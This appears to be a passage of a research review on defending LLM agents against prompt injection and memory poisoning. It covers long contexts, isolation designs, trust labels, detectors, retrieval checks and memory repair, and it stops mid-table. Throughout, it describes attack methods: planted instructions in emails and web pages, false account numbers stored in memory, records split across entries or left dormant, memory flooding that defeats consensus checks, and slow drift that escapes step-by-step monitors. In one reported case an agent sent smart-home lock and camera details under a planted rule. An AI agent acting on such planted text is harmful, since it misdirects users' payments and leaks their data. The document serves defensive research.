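No published test appears to measure whether current frontier models keep following a rule as the context approaches a million tokens. The closest is *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that measures how well models find facts in a reference work about an invented universe. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received up to 512,000 tokens of it. Recall stayed near its maximum until roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. The models never invented a missing fact in 5,760 attempts to make them. Near their practical limits, they instead declined to answer up to 79 to 90 percent of the time. Failing to find a fact is different from breaking a rule, but a model that can't find the user's rule is unlikely to follow it.

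A larger context window may also encourage developers to add more rules. In a separate experiment, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules to follow at once. With 80 or more rules, no model produced an answer that satisfied them all.

Safety filters also do worse on longer inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) found that as harmless text expanded the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of harmful inputs that filters caught fell from 76 to 25 percent. When the harmful passage was repeated to fill the added space instead, the share fell only from 85 to 68 percent, so most of the first drop came from the harmless text. A larger window would let a filter read a whole email instead of only its opening, but reading the email in short, overlapping pieces, as HaloGuard does, may work better.

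### What carries over to the next session

A larger context window delays the loss of a rule, but the model may become less reliable at following the rules that remain. It also does not stop text already in long-term memory from entering new sessions. A false invoice address takes up only a few dozen tokens, so the harness can load it whatever the window's size. A larger window prevents some memory writes triggered by overflow, but not other memory writes.

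A larger window can even help the attacker. A hostile web page that would have dropped out of a small window stays in a large one for the rest of the day. If the session eventually compacts, its length offers little protection, since Dabirsiaghi's forged approval still reached the summary at about 908,000 tokens. A developer might also use the extra space to load every stored memory instead of searching for the relevant ones. That would remove the accidental protection of a search like Graphiti's, which often missed the planted text.

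## Does keeping contexts and memories apart stop contamination?

An obvious defense against planted text is isolation, which means keeping the text out of most contexts or limiting what it can do there. The term can refer to four designs, each of which leaves a different gap.

| Isolation | What it separates | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session or no memory | One session from earlier ones | Text carried over in the history or the memory feature | Files, skills and scheduled jobs that the agent left behind |
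| Separate memories | One user, project or kind of work from another | Text from one user's session that reaches another user | Text that enters and acts within the same memory |
| Worker contexts | The agent that makes decisions from the raw material | Instructions in web pages and emails | False data in the results that workers may return |
| Enforced labels | Untrusted data from the power to authorise actions | Risky actions that rest on untrusted text | False facts in answers; text that loses its label |

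### Fresh sessions and disabled memory

Xie and colleagues tested how well a fresh session protects an agent that keeps its stored state. After each attack, they ended the session, discarded its history and started a new session. The attacks still succeeded in an average of 41.9 percent of cases across five models and three kinds of work.

Agents can still store information elsewhere when their memory feature is switched off. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of agents whose system prompts gave them harmful goals. When researchers disabled the memory interface, some of the agents passed those goals on through shared files. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared session context, memory and reusable skills as carriers of planted text, and found that skills were the most vulnerable overall.

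In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe how scheduled jobs and altered files can also carry contamination between sessions. They trace through OpenClaw's code how an untrusted input can become a job that runs later with no attacker present, but they leave experiments for future work. To isolate a session fully, a developer would have to rebuild the whole workspace each time, including its skills, schedules and settings. Even then, connected accounts would keep any changes the agent had made.

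How much usefulness an agent loses through isolation depends on how much the user relies on its memory. In *MemLineage*, a paper on a defense for agent memory, Ouyang and Hou (2026) simulated an agent that receives nothing from its memory. It blocked all three scripted attacks but failed all four legitimate workflows. The failures were inevitable because every workflow depended on something the agent had stored. For a one-off job such as translating a document, the user would lose very little by starting a fresh session in a clean workspace.

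### Separate memories for separate users

A harness can keep long-term memory but store each user's entries separately and search only the current user's. This works well against leaks between users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes MemLeak, a study with synthetic users in which one user's information reached others because searches drew on a shared pool. Dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership before the results reached the model each stopped this leak.

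However, teams often share memory on purpose so that an agent can reuse what it learned while helping a colleague. Contamination can then happen without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong count.

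The researchers tested two kinds of shared store, both with GPT-4o. In one, a health-records agent saved past questions with the code that answered them, and retrieved these as examples. In the other, a Slack assistant could see every user's whole conversation history. They wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the user who stated it, and paired each with up to three related tasks from another user. The agent could complete all of these tasks correctly when the convention wasn't in the store. A run counted as contaminated if adding the convention changed the result.

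They then tried cleaning each interaction before storage. A model rewrote it to keep the task, the facts and the useful steps, and to remove personal preferences, local definitions and procedures. If the model couldn't separate them, the harness stored nothing. The table gives contamination rates before and after cleaning. (MIMIC-III and eICU are databases of intensive care patients.)

| Shared store | Meaning of a term | Treatment of results, such as rounding | Procedure | All conventions |
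|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code, MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| Stored code, eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Conversation, Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning nearly eliminated contamination from conversations but left much of it in stored code. The cleaner deleted the sentence that asked for rounded costs, but the rounding function stayed in the code, and the agent copied it. The agent copied more code on MIMIC-III, where the complicated structure makes new queries harder to write. Procedures, such as the order in which to join tables, were the hardest to remove because they shape a whole program, so there is no single line to delete. On eICU, almost all the failures were confident wrong answers instead of visible errors, so the user would have had no reason to check them.

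The raw rates of 57 to 71 percent show that GPT-4o usually fails to notice when a colleague's rule doesn't apply. They don't estimate how often contamination happens in an office, because the researchers designed each convention to be wrong for the later tasks and had only 9 to 14 conventions per dataset.

Giving every user a separate memory would have prevented all of these errors, but it would also have prevented all useful reuse between users. It wouldn't stop a user's own rule for one dashboard from causing errors in another project unless memory were also divided by project. Dividing memory by kind of work would do less against attackers, because the planted text in MemoryDojo did most of its damage in the kind of work it was written for.

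Sharing all users' preferences and telling the model whose is whose does not reliably prevent contamination. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the harness labeled each preference with its owner and told the model to treat other users' preferences only as weak hints. In the coding tasks, the prompt also stated that other users' rules must not override the current user's. Several models still applied the wrong person's preferences, such as another programmer's naming convention or another customer's taste for business-class flights. Labels are much weaker protection than a search that never returns other users' entries, because the model can disregard a label. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, instead makes memories private by default and never automatically shares those with high-sensitivity labels.

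Keeping contexts and memories apart doesn't protect a user from material that enters through their own session. Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock worked even though each user had a separate memory.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a small study, shows the same limit in two robots, Alice and Bob, whose actions normally come from a single model call that includes both robots' observations. An instruction planted in Alice's observations affected Bob in all five runs of one batch and three of five in another. Giving each robot a separate call stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a planner and a combined memory. It didn't make either robot resistant to instructions in its own observations.

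### Workers that read untrusted material

The agent that makes decisions would be safer if it never read a hostile page. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea, with a design modelled on the way operating systems keep the memory of different programs apart.

The main agent holds the user's request and the conversation. Before it calls a tool, it has to declare which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address for each colleague in a list. The tool's output goes to a temporary worker agent that sees neither the user's request nor the conversation. The worker extracts the requested fields and returns them as JSON, and the harness then discards the worker's context. Because the main agent declares the fields in advance, text on a web page can't make it request more.

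If a worker needs another tool to finish its job, and that tool could change something outside the agent, such as by sending a message, a validator model first compares the proposed call with the user's request. The validator sees a list of previous calls but none of the raw output, so hostile text in a page can't reach it directly. If the validator rejects the call, another model, the sanitiser, deletes anything in the tool output that resembles an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

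Wen and colleagues removed these parts in turn and tested each version on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Isolation only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.5% | 50.2% | 8.6% |
| Isolation, no sanitiser | 57.7% | 52.5% | 1.5% |
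| Isolation, sanitiser on all output, no validator | 50.9% | 53.2% | 0.2% |

Isolation alone cut attack success by more than 90%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Adding the validator and the sanitiser restored task completion. Sanitising everything was slightly safer but removed information needed for the tasks.

The undefended runs suggest why isolation helps so much. In tasks that took four tool calls, planted text succeeded 61 percent of the time if it arrived with the first result, 15 percent with the second and 6 percent with the third. Text that arrives early stays in the context for every later decision. (The tasks also differ in which call brings the text, so position may not explain the whole gap.)

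According to its abstract, AgentSys slightly improves usefulness. This is true with GPT-4o-mini, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful on 97 tasks. With four of the six models, the agent completed fewer tasks with AgentSys than without it.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, AgentSys | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
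| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 64.4% | 30.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 76.7% | 51.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8% | 74.9% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3% | 84.1% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 72.7% | 36.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 26.4% | 14.1% | 3.5% |

GPT-5.1 already resisted most of these attacks. AgentSys stopped most of the rest but lowered the model's task completion rate by about ten percentage points. When Wen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini, it also used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The added protection could still be worth these drawbacks for an agent that handles payments.

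### What a worker is allowed to return

An attacker who knows the design will target the fields the worker returns. When Wen and colleagues planted instructions for the worker to add an extra field to its result, attack success rose from 0.8 to 1.4 percent. An automated search, in which another model repeatedly refined the text, reached 2.1 percent overall and 6.9 percent on the banking tasks. These rates are low, but the search ran only against GPT-4o-mini.

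The channel lets through more than the paper's phrase "schema-validated" suggests. The main agent checks only that the result is a valid JSON object. The declared schema is guidance for the worker, which can depart from it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can carry an attacker's words, since a field meant for a name can also hold a sentence.

A more basic problem is that a worker can do its job correctly and still return false information. In the tenant example, the landlord's notice contains an attacker's account number. The main agent asks a worker for the rent account in the notice, and the worker correctly returns the attacker's. The result has the right form and contains no instruction to remove. The validator doesn't check the payment either, because it reviews only the calls that workers make, and the main agent pays the rent itself. AgentDojo's attacks depend on the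 agent carrying out a planted instruction, so we can infer very little about this case from the 0.8 percent figure.

The figures also apply only within a session. Ouyang and Hou searched AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 attacker tasks and found none that involved several sessions or lasting memory. Separate worker contexts should help protect memory too, because the main agent has less hostile text to save. But if the memory system extracts facts from a complete log that includes the workers' contexts, planted text could reach memory without passing through the main agent. No published test appears to measure how often poisoned memories form when workers have separate contexts.

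### Labels that software enforces

In Wen and colleagues' comparison, no attack succeeded against two older designs, but both failed most ordinary tasks. IsolateGPT, which gives each application its own sandbox, completed only 6 percent of them, and CaMeL completed 30 percent. Wen and colleagues ran both on GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might complete more tasks under the same restrictions.

CaMeL gives untrusted text to a model that can't use tools. Only structured results that pass a policy check go back to the privileged model that plans the work. CaMeL belongs to a family of designs based on information-flow control, an established computer security method in which software labels each piece of data, updates the labels as the data moves, and checks them before allowing an action.

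*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes how this works in an agent. The user's messages and the operator's instructions normally start as trusted. A tool result takes its label from the data the tool read, with one label for the whole result or one for each field. When the model proposes a tool call, the harness checks the labels on the call and its arguments against a security policy. If the policy requires a trusted recipient for every invoice, an address from a stranger's email would fail the check however the email was worded.

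The difficulty is what happens inside the model. Ordinary software can often track which input produced which output, but nobody can do this precisely for a language model. The safe rule is to assume that every input influenced the output $y$:

$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n).$$

Here $\ell(x_i)$ is the label of the $i$-th input, and $\sqcup$ combines labels, keeping every restriction. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", one untrusted input makes the whole output untrusted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the result label explosion. After an hour of browsing, almost everything carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that an agent may legitimately need to follow outside documentation, which a strict policy would prevent.

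Ouyang and Hou measured this drawback in a small test of 13 actions, such as payments and emails, in which trusted evidence sat beside untrusted text. A rule that treated the whole context as untrusted blocked all 13. A finer rule checked the source of each argument, so a payment could go ahead if the recipient and the amount came from a trusted bill. If an attacker had supplied either value, the harness replaced it with the one from the bill. This rule allowed 9 of the 13 actions and blocked the attacker's value every time.

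The finer rule needs a trusted source for the right answer. In a related test on six AgentDojo banking cases, with an agent deliberately made easy to fool, the rule cut successful attacks from six to none and raised completed tasks from two to four. But the trusted values came from the benchmark's answer data, which stood in for a bank's authenticated records.

### Labels that outlast the session

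Most of these systems track labels within one run and, as Ouyang and Hou point out, lose them when the agent summarises a web page into memory. Typed roles and the witnessed-request gate keep track of the user's words when a session is compacted. Long-term memory needs a record that survives from one session to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tracker called NeuroTaint that saves its labels at the end of one session and reloads them with the stored notes in another, three days later in the paper's example.

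The defense in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* stores the labels with each memory. It ranks sources in six levels: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If a claim $q$ in a memory rests on the observations $o_1, \dots, o_n$, then

$$\text{authority}(q) \le \min_i\, \text{authority}(o_i).$$

A summary can therefore preserve what an email claimed but can't give it the authority of the user's own history. Only an event that the platform recorded, such as a click on a confirmation button, can raise the level. A note that the user has confirmed something leaves the level unchanged.

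The harness then requires more authority for riskier actions. An external memory is enough for reading. Opening a page or moving around a site requires user history, while sending, buying or changing a password requires confirmation. In the invoice example, the false address could stay in memory and even appear in an answer, but no email would go to it until the user confirmed it.

Without the gate, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the attacker's action in 93.3 percent of the synthetic cases. The gate stopped all of these and still allowed confirmed actions. The legitimate actions in this evaluation came with a recorded confirmation, so the results don't show how often users would have to confirm actions in ordinary use. Under the published policy, even the user's own history isn't enough to authorize sending an email. People who see confirmation prompts all day may start approving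 them without reading, and the paper's threat model excludes attacks that trick the user into a real confirmation.

MemLineage is designed to record which older memories influenced each new one. Every entry has a cryptographic signature and a list of parent memories, each with a weight for how much it contributed. In one version, a second model estimates the weights. An untrusted label passes from parent to child if the weight is above a threshold $\tau$, and the harness refuses sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted memory. The agent may still use untrusted memories to answer ordinary questions.

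This reduces label explosion, but a long chain of summaries can shed the label. Suppose the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent with each rewriting, so that at step $k$

$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,k-1}.$$

With $\tau = 0.3$, the label survives four steps, because $w_4 \approx 0.31$. At the fifth step, $w_5 \approx 0.22$, so the system treats the descendant as trusted. Memories that renew themselves over many sessions could produce chains this long. The default settings also fail if the agent doesn't record the untrusted parent. In scripted checks, a stricter mode blocked both failures, partly by refusing any sensitive action based on a memory without recorded parents. This rule would presumably block some legitimate actions too.

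Ouyang and Hou also ran one of the few tests of such labels across sessions with live models. In the first session, the agent summarised a vendor's document into memory. In the second, it saw only the summary. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent performed the attacker's action in 5 of 20 undefended trials and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 2 of 10 and none of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action. Signatures alone don't solve the problem, because the agent did write the summary, so its signature is valid.

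### Poisoned facts under a correct label

Even a label that survives every rewriting restricts only certain uses of a memory. *AgentKernel* marks retrieved memories as data that cannot act as instructions, but a false fact can still mislead the agent when treated as data. By design, both MemLineage and the authority gate let untrusted memories inform answers, since blocking them would deprive the user of most of what the agent has learned from reading.

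In Xie and colleagues' experiments, which had none of these defenses, attacks that planted a false fact succeeded in 73.6 percent of cases, compared with 35.5 percent for attacks on actions. The labels are therefore strongest against attacks on actions, the less successful kind. If a poisoned memory gives the wrong account number for a supplier, the gate can stop the agent from sending money to that account. But the user may still ask the agent for the number, get the attacker's, and make the payment at the bank.

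## Can poisoned memory be caught or cleaned up?

A label limits what a false memory can trigger but leaves it in place. Removing it requires checking what it says. A harness can check an entry before storing it, when a search returns it, or before the agent acts on it. If these checks all fail, the user or the agent has to repair the memory afterwards.

### Checks before writing

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing prompt-injection detectors also catch the attacks in MPBench, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. The table separates strong-signal attacks, which contain a visible pattern, from weak-signal ones, which don't.

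| Detector | All attacks flagged | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, adapted | 48% | 48% | 47% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| CommandSans, adapted | 61% | 73% | 43% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1.0% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 74% | 42% | 2.7% |

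DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a large general-purpose model as its detector, had the best balance but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Adapting the detectors had mixed results, although Dash and colleagues conclude that it doesn't meaningfully help. PromptArmor got worse, while CommandSans caught more attacks and made about a fifth as many mistakes. PIGuard caught far more weak-signal attacks after retraining but raised 16 times as many false alarms.

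Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is hostile. PromptArmor would catch it about two thirds of the time and would also flag about ten of the 999 harmless documents, or roughly 15 false alarms for each attack caught. That may be acceptable if the harness just doesn't store anything from a flagged document, but it's much less acceptable if the user has to review each one.

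All four detectors look for something suspicious in the incoming text. Dash and colleagues recommend checking the proposed memory instead, against rules about what the agent may store, what it may do and which addresses it may contact. For example, a company could accept payment details only from its accounts system. The harness would then reject a false account number without judging whether the email sounded honest. Their experiments don't test this recommendation.

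Sunil and colleagues built and tested a check on proposed memories for their health-records agent. The check gives each entry a trust score from 0 to 1. The score drops if the agent's code contains dangerous operations, if its answer disagrees with the correct one, or if the text matches a known attack pattern, such as telling the agent to use one patient's number in place of another's. The harness stores only entries with high scores. When it later searches the memory, it lowers the scores of older entries and leaves out any that fall below a threshold.

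The experiment used 101 poisoned queries with each of two models, and the same model served as agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the check rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones. This kept out malicious entries but left the agent with an empty memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the check accepted 82 of 151 entries, of which 54 were poisoned. Every accepted entry scored 1.0, so the filter at retrieval would have removed none of them.

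Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a defense needs a carefully calibrated threshold. Their Gemini results suggest a more basic problem. The model was confident in both the 54 poisoned entries and the 28 harmless ones, and their scores were identical, so no threshold could separate them. The score also relied partly on the dataset's correct answers, which a hospital wouldn't have when a clinician asks a new question. Their other suggestion is more promising: check any claim that a patient's number has changed against a database that the agent can't alter.

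### Records that look harmless one at a time

*MemPoison* retested both of Sunil and colleagues' defenses, along with others, on 1,227 cases and ten models. The cases cover three kinds of attack: a single harmful record, harmful content split across several records, and a record that stays dormant until something triggers it.

The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent gave the attacker's answer. The last column shows accuracy when nobody had attacked the memory.

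| Defense | Single record | Split records | Dormant record | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Model judges each entry before writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| Sunil and colleagues, input moderation | 15% | 32% | 40% | 93.6% |
| Sunil and colleagues, memory sanitisation | 8% | 30% | 37% | 93.0% |
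| Novelty filter | 41% | 20% | 54% | 94.0% |
| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 50% | 45% | 69% | 61.3% |
| Combined defense | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

(A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds surprising. The combined defense uses checks before writing, an anomaly filter and weighted retrieval.)

The paper attributes the weaker results for split and dormant records to a structural blind spot in checks made before a record is written. This argument is sound for split records, since no single record contains the harm, but it's less convincing for dormant ones. The paper's example of a dormant record is an instruction to send a blind copy of every month-end report to an outside address. The whole instruction is in one entry, so a check can read it before it takes effect. The model that judged each entry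 stopped about three quarters of the dormant attacks, a similar proportion to that for single records.

Weighting the search by source reliability barely reduced the success of attacks stored in a single record, but it cut the success of attacks split across several records by two thirds, probably because a split attack fails if the search misses any piece. When a search returned all the pieces, they caused the harm in 84 percent of cases.

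The combined defense was the strongest, though its parts overlap. If the consistency check, the novelty filter and the weighted search missed split attacks independently of each other, then all three together would let through about

$$52\% \times \frac{23}{52} \times \frac{20}{52} \times \frac{17}{52} \approx 3\%.$$

The actual figure was 12 percent, so the checks tend to miss the same cases.

Most of the defenses lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but the standard perplexity filter made the agent get more than a third of ordinary tasks wrong. The small losses may understate the harm, because wrongly rejecting a memory lowers accuracy only if a test task needs that memory.

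### Cleaning before or after the summary

A harness that writes summaries to memory can filter the original messages or the finished summary. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured what a filter misses if it reads only the summary. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 online discussions twice each, once with a hostile agent replying first and once with a constructive one. Later agents had neutral instructions and saw a running summary as well as the message they were answering. A classifier scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

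Let $M_t$ be the summary at step $t$ and $v_{t+1}$ the next message. The hidden effect of the hostile reply is the difference in the next message's average toxicity, counting only summaries below the alarm level $\tau$:

$$\text{SPG}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\text{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \text{tox}(M_t) < \tau,\ \text{hostile}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \text{tox}(M_t) < \tau,\ \text{neutral}].$$

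Every summary scored below the alarm level, with an average of 0.085 in the hostile version. But the next messages averaged 0.141 in the hostile version and 0.001 in the neutral one. In one example, the summary left out the insults but kept the confrontational account of the exchange, and the next agent gave a hostile reply.

Part of that gap came from the message each agent was answering, which could be hostile. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but the average rise in toxicity across the whole discussion was 0.012. Since every summary had passed the filter, these two figures would be similar if each reply counted equally in both, so the size of the summary's own effect is uncertain.

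| Control, GPT-4o-mini | Average rise in toxicity | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Redact toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Wang and colleagues recommend cleaning the text before summarising it. The table supports this, but cleaning the messages also removed the hostility from the message that the next agent answered, so some of the improvement did not come from the summary. With Llama-3.1-8B, cleaning only the summaries reduced the hidden gap slightly more (from 0.015 to 0.003) than cleaning only the messages (to 0.005), although the differences are within the margin of error. Doing both reduced it to 0.001. Filtering only the agents' replies left the gap almost unchanged.

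The experiment concerns tone, so it's unclear how well its numbers apply to planted instructions. The advice still makes sense for them, because a false invoice address may arrive with a command that a detector could recognise, and a summariser can drop the command but keep the address. Before summarising, the harness also still has a record of where the address came from.

### Checks at retrieval

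*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that defenses have focused on retrieval more than on any other stage. One advantage of checking memories at retrieval is that the harness has the task and can examine several memories together. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *A-MemGuard* on this basis. They argue that a planted record may do harm only in a particular context, so an auditor who reads the records one at a time can miss it.

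*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), a paper on memory repair, describes the defense. The harness retrieves several related memories, and the model reasons about the task from each one separately. Suppose four past invoices lead it to write only to the client, while a fifth leads it to add an outside address. The harness drops the fifth memory because the reasoning from it differs from the rest. It also stores a short lesson about the error, which the agent can consult in later tasks.

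*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95 percent of attacks while reducing throughput by about 15 percent. But the survey names the wrong authors for A-MemGuard and describes it as a check before writing to memory, so these figures need confirmation.

Later work identifies two situations in which consensus doesn't help. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defense, states that A-MemGuard works against a few planted entries but fails when an attacker floods the memory with consistent ones. If three of five retrieved memories are poisoned, the two genuine ones become the outliers, and the harness could store a lesson against them. An attacker may not need to plant many entries, because an agent that has already sent several invoices to a false address has created consistent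 records of its own.

The opposite problem arises when there is only one relevant memory. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in the *MemForm* benchmark (2026) skips the consensus check in this case because there are no other records to compare. Many of the facts an attacker would want to falsify, such as a supplier's account number, probably appear in memory just once.

A developer could retrieve more memories to give the check more to compare, but this also retrieves more poisoned ones. In Sunil and colleagues' undefended agent, raising the limit from three past exchanges to five and then ten increased attack success with GPT-4o-mini from 6 percent to 20 and then 38 percent. With Llama, it rose from 0 percent to 13 and then 27 percent. Keeping the limit low is therefore an easy defense, provided the memory already contains good examples.

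Flooding may leave traces in the entries' metadata. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das propose examining the metadata of all retrieved entries together, because an attacker who plants many entries often has only a few accounts or one data feed to plant them through. They also point out that no existing defense guarantees a limit on false positives that holds after the developer switches models. A developer who upgrades the agent's model would therefore have to measure the false-positive rate again.

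Ouyang and Hou note a further weakness in filters that read only the content of retrieved entries. These filters rely on poisoned entries looking different from harmless ones, but a summary that the agent wrote from a hostile document is a genuine summary in the agent's usual style. Hermes has such a filter in its built-in memory, which keeps entries with known threat patterns out of the prompt when a session starts. The complete attacks in MemSecBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, still succeeded against that memory in 35 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model.

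The filter also has to check everything that enters the context. In the run where Yang and colleagues saw Memora add a poisoned session through a link, a filter that checked only the 12 facts the search returned would have missed the planted text.

### Checks before an action

In MemSecBench, agents recalled the malicious content in 76 percent of all cases and adopted it in 54 percent, and the complete attack succeeded in 50 percent. Once an agent in these configurations had decided to follow the planted rule, it caused the harm about 94 percent of the time.

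The authority rules that limit what an untrusted memory can trigger are one way to fill that gap. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a related design, PerMIT, in which a confirmation covers one exact value and one tool. If the user approves a particular address for outgoing invoices, the agent can't substitute another address or use the approved one for something else. The user still has to know that the address is right, and frequent requests would again lead people to approve things without reading them.

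Checking each action separately also makes gradual changes hard to see. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that followed 2,614 simulated attacks over many steps. The attacks used chains of poisoned steps, rewritten policies, hidden triggers or slow drift. Slow drift and hidden triggers could pass evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. If an agent's spending limit rises by a few dollars a week, for example, no single purchase looks very different from the one before, so a monitor would have to compare today's behavior with that of several months ago to notice the change. Because the attacks were simulated, the study shows that such attacks can escape a step-by-step check, but not how common they are.

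### Repairing the memory

A user who suspects a problem can ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen and colleagues tested this after every successful write. They asked the agent to compare its memory with the authoritative files in the workspace, correct or delete only what was clearly unsafe, and leave the rest alone. The request was the same each time and didn't name the bad entry.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted rule in 86.3 percent of cases, but kept every harmless memory they were supposed to keep in only 62.5 percent. They did both in 56.1 percent, so in about three cases out of ten they dealt with the planted rule but lost at least one legitimate memory. This loss from false positives is much larger than the accuracy losses that *MemPoison* measured for most filters.

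The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did both.

| Memory system | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | Hermes, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 46% | 70% | 88% | 37% | 47% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 35% | 65% | 86% | 32% | 60% | 62% |
| Mem0-Graph | 39% | 56% | 87% | 32% | 55% | 35% |
| A-MEM | 88% | 89% | 93% | 21% | 49% | 24% |

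With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, repair succeeded in 93 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 24 percent on Hermes, so the model and memory system alone don't determine the result. Resistance to attack is also a poor predictor of repair. On OpenClaw with DeepSeek, replacing the built-in memory with A-MEM barely changed the attack success rate (59 to 56 percent) but nearly doubled the repair success rate. Each configuration ran each case once, and the judge model agreed with human labels about 91 percent of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

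The test was also easier than many real clean-ups. The workspace contained reliable files that the agent could use to recognise the planted rule, and the repair began straight after the rule was saved, before the agent had acted on it and created further records. A user whose assistant has stored a false preference may have no such file and may not suspect anything. If the agent does act oddly, asking for its reasons can help. In one case, OpenClaw had saved a planted rule about sharing smart-home data, including lock and camera details, as "Rule 6" and cited it by that name when it sent the data.

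MemSecBench judges a repair by what is left in memory and doesn't give the agent another task afterwards. The best evidence on whether behavior returns to normal comes from *MemPoison*, which reran corrupted tasks with the poisoned records removed from the search results. The agent's answer became correct in 96 percent of cases with a single record, 89 percent with split records and 92 percent with dormant ones. Removing the poisoned records therefore usually restores the correct answer, at least when somebody knows exactly which records they are.

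Finding all the poisoned entries is harder, because a single write can leave several copies. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, Letta stored the injected email instruction in both its core notes and its archive. If a user deleted only the visible note, a later search could still retrieve the archived copy. Any entries the agent created by acting on the instruction would also remain, and their wording may differ too much from the original for a text search to find them.

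A harness can trace the memories derived from a poisoned one only if it has recorded what each memory came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* gives the example of Zep Agent Skills, which links the parts of a skill to the past runs that support them. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system hides dependent skills from search until they are repaired.

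## Which truncation and compaction policies reduce the risk?

Truncation and compaction remove text automatically whenever the context fills up, whereas cleaning a memory requires judging each entry. A good policy would keep the user's and operator's rules and remove any text that an attacker planted. Policies that do one of these well often do the other badly. Most choose what to keep by its position, age or apparent importance, and an attacker's sentence can match the user's on all three.

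A harness that keeps only recent turns will eventually drop a web page that contains a hidden instruction, but it will also drop a rule the user typed at the start of the conversation. A harness that protects the opening of the conversation keeps that rule, along with any untrusted text the user pasted there, such as a stranger's email.

### Keeping the start, the end or a summary

Chen compared four policies by how often agents broke a rule after the harness had shortened the history. The table's last column follows from how each policy works rather than from test results.

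| Policy | What it keeps | Rule violations | Planted text it would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency truncation | The latest turns | 38% | Anything the agent read recently |
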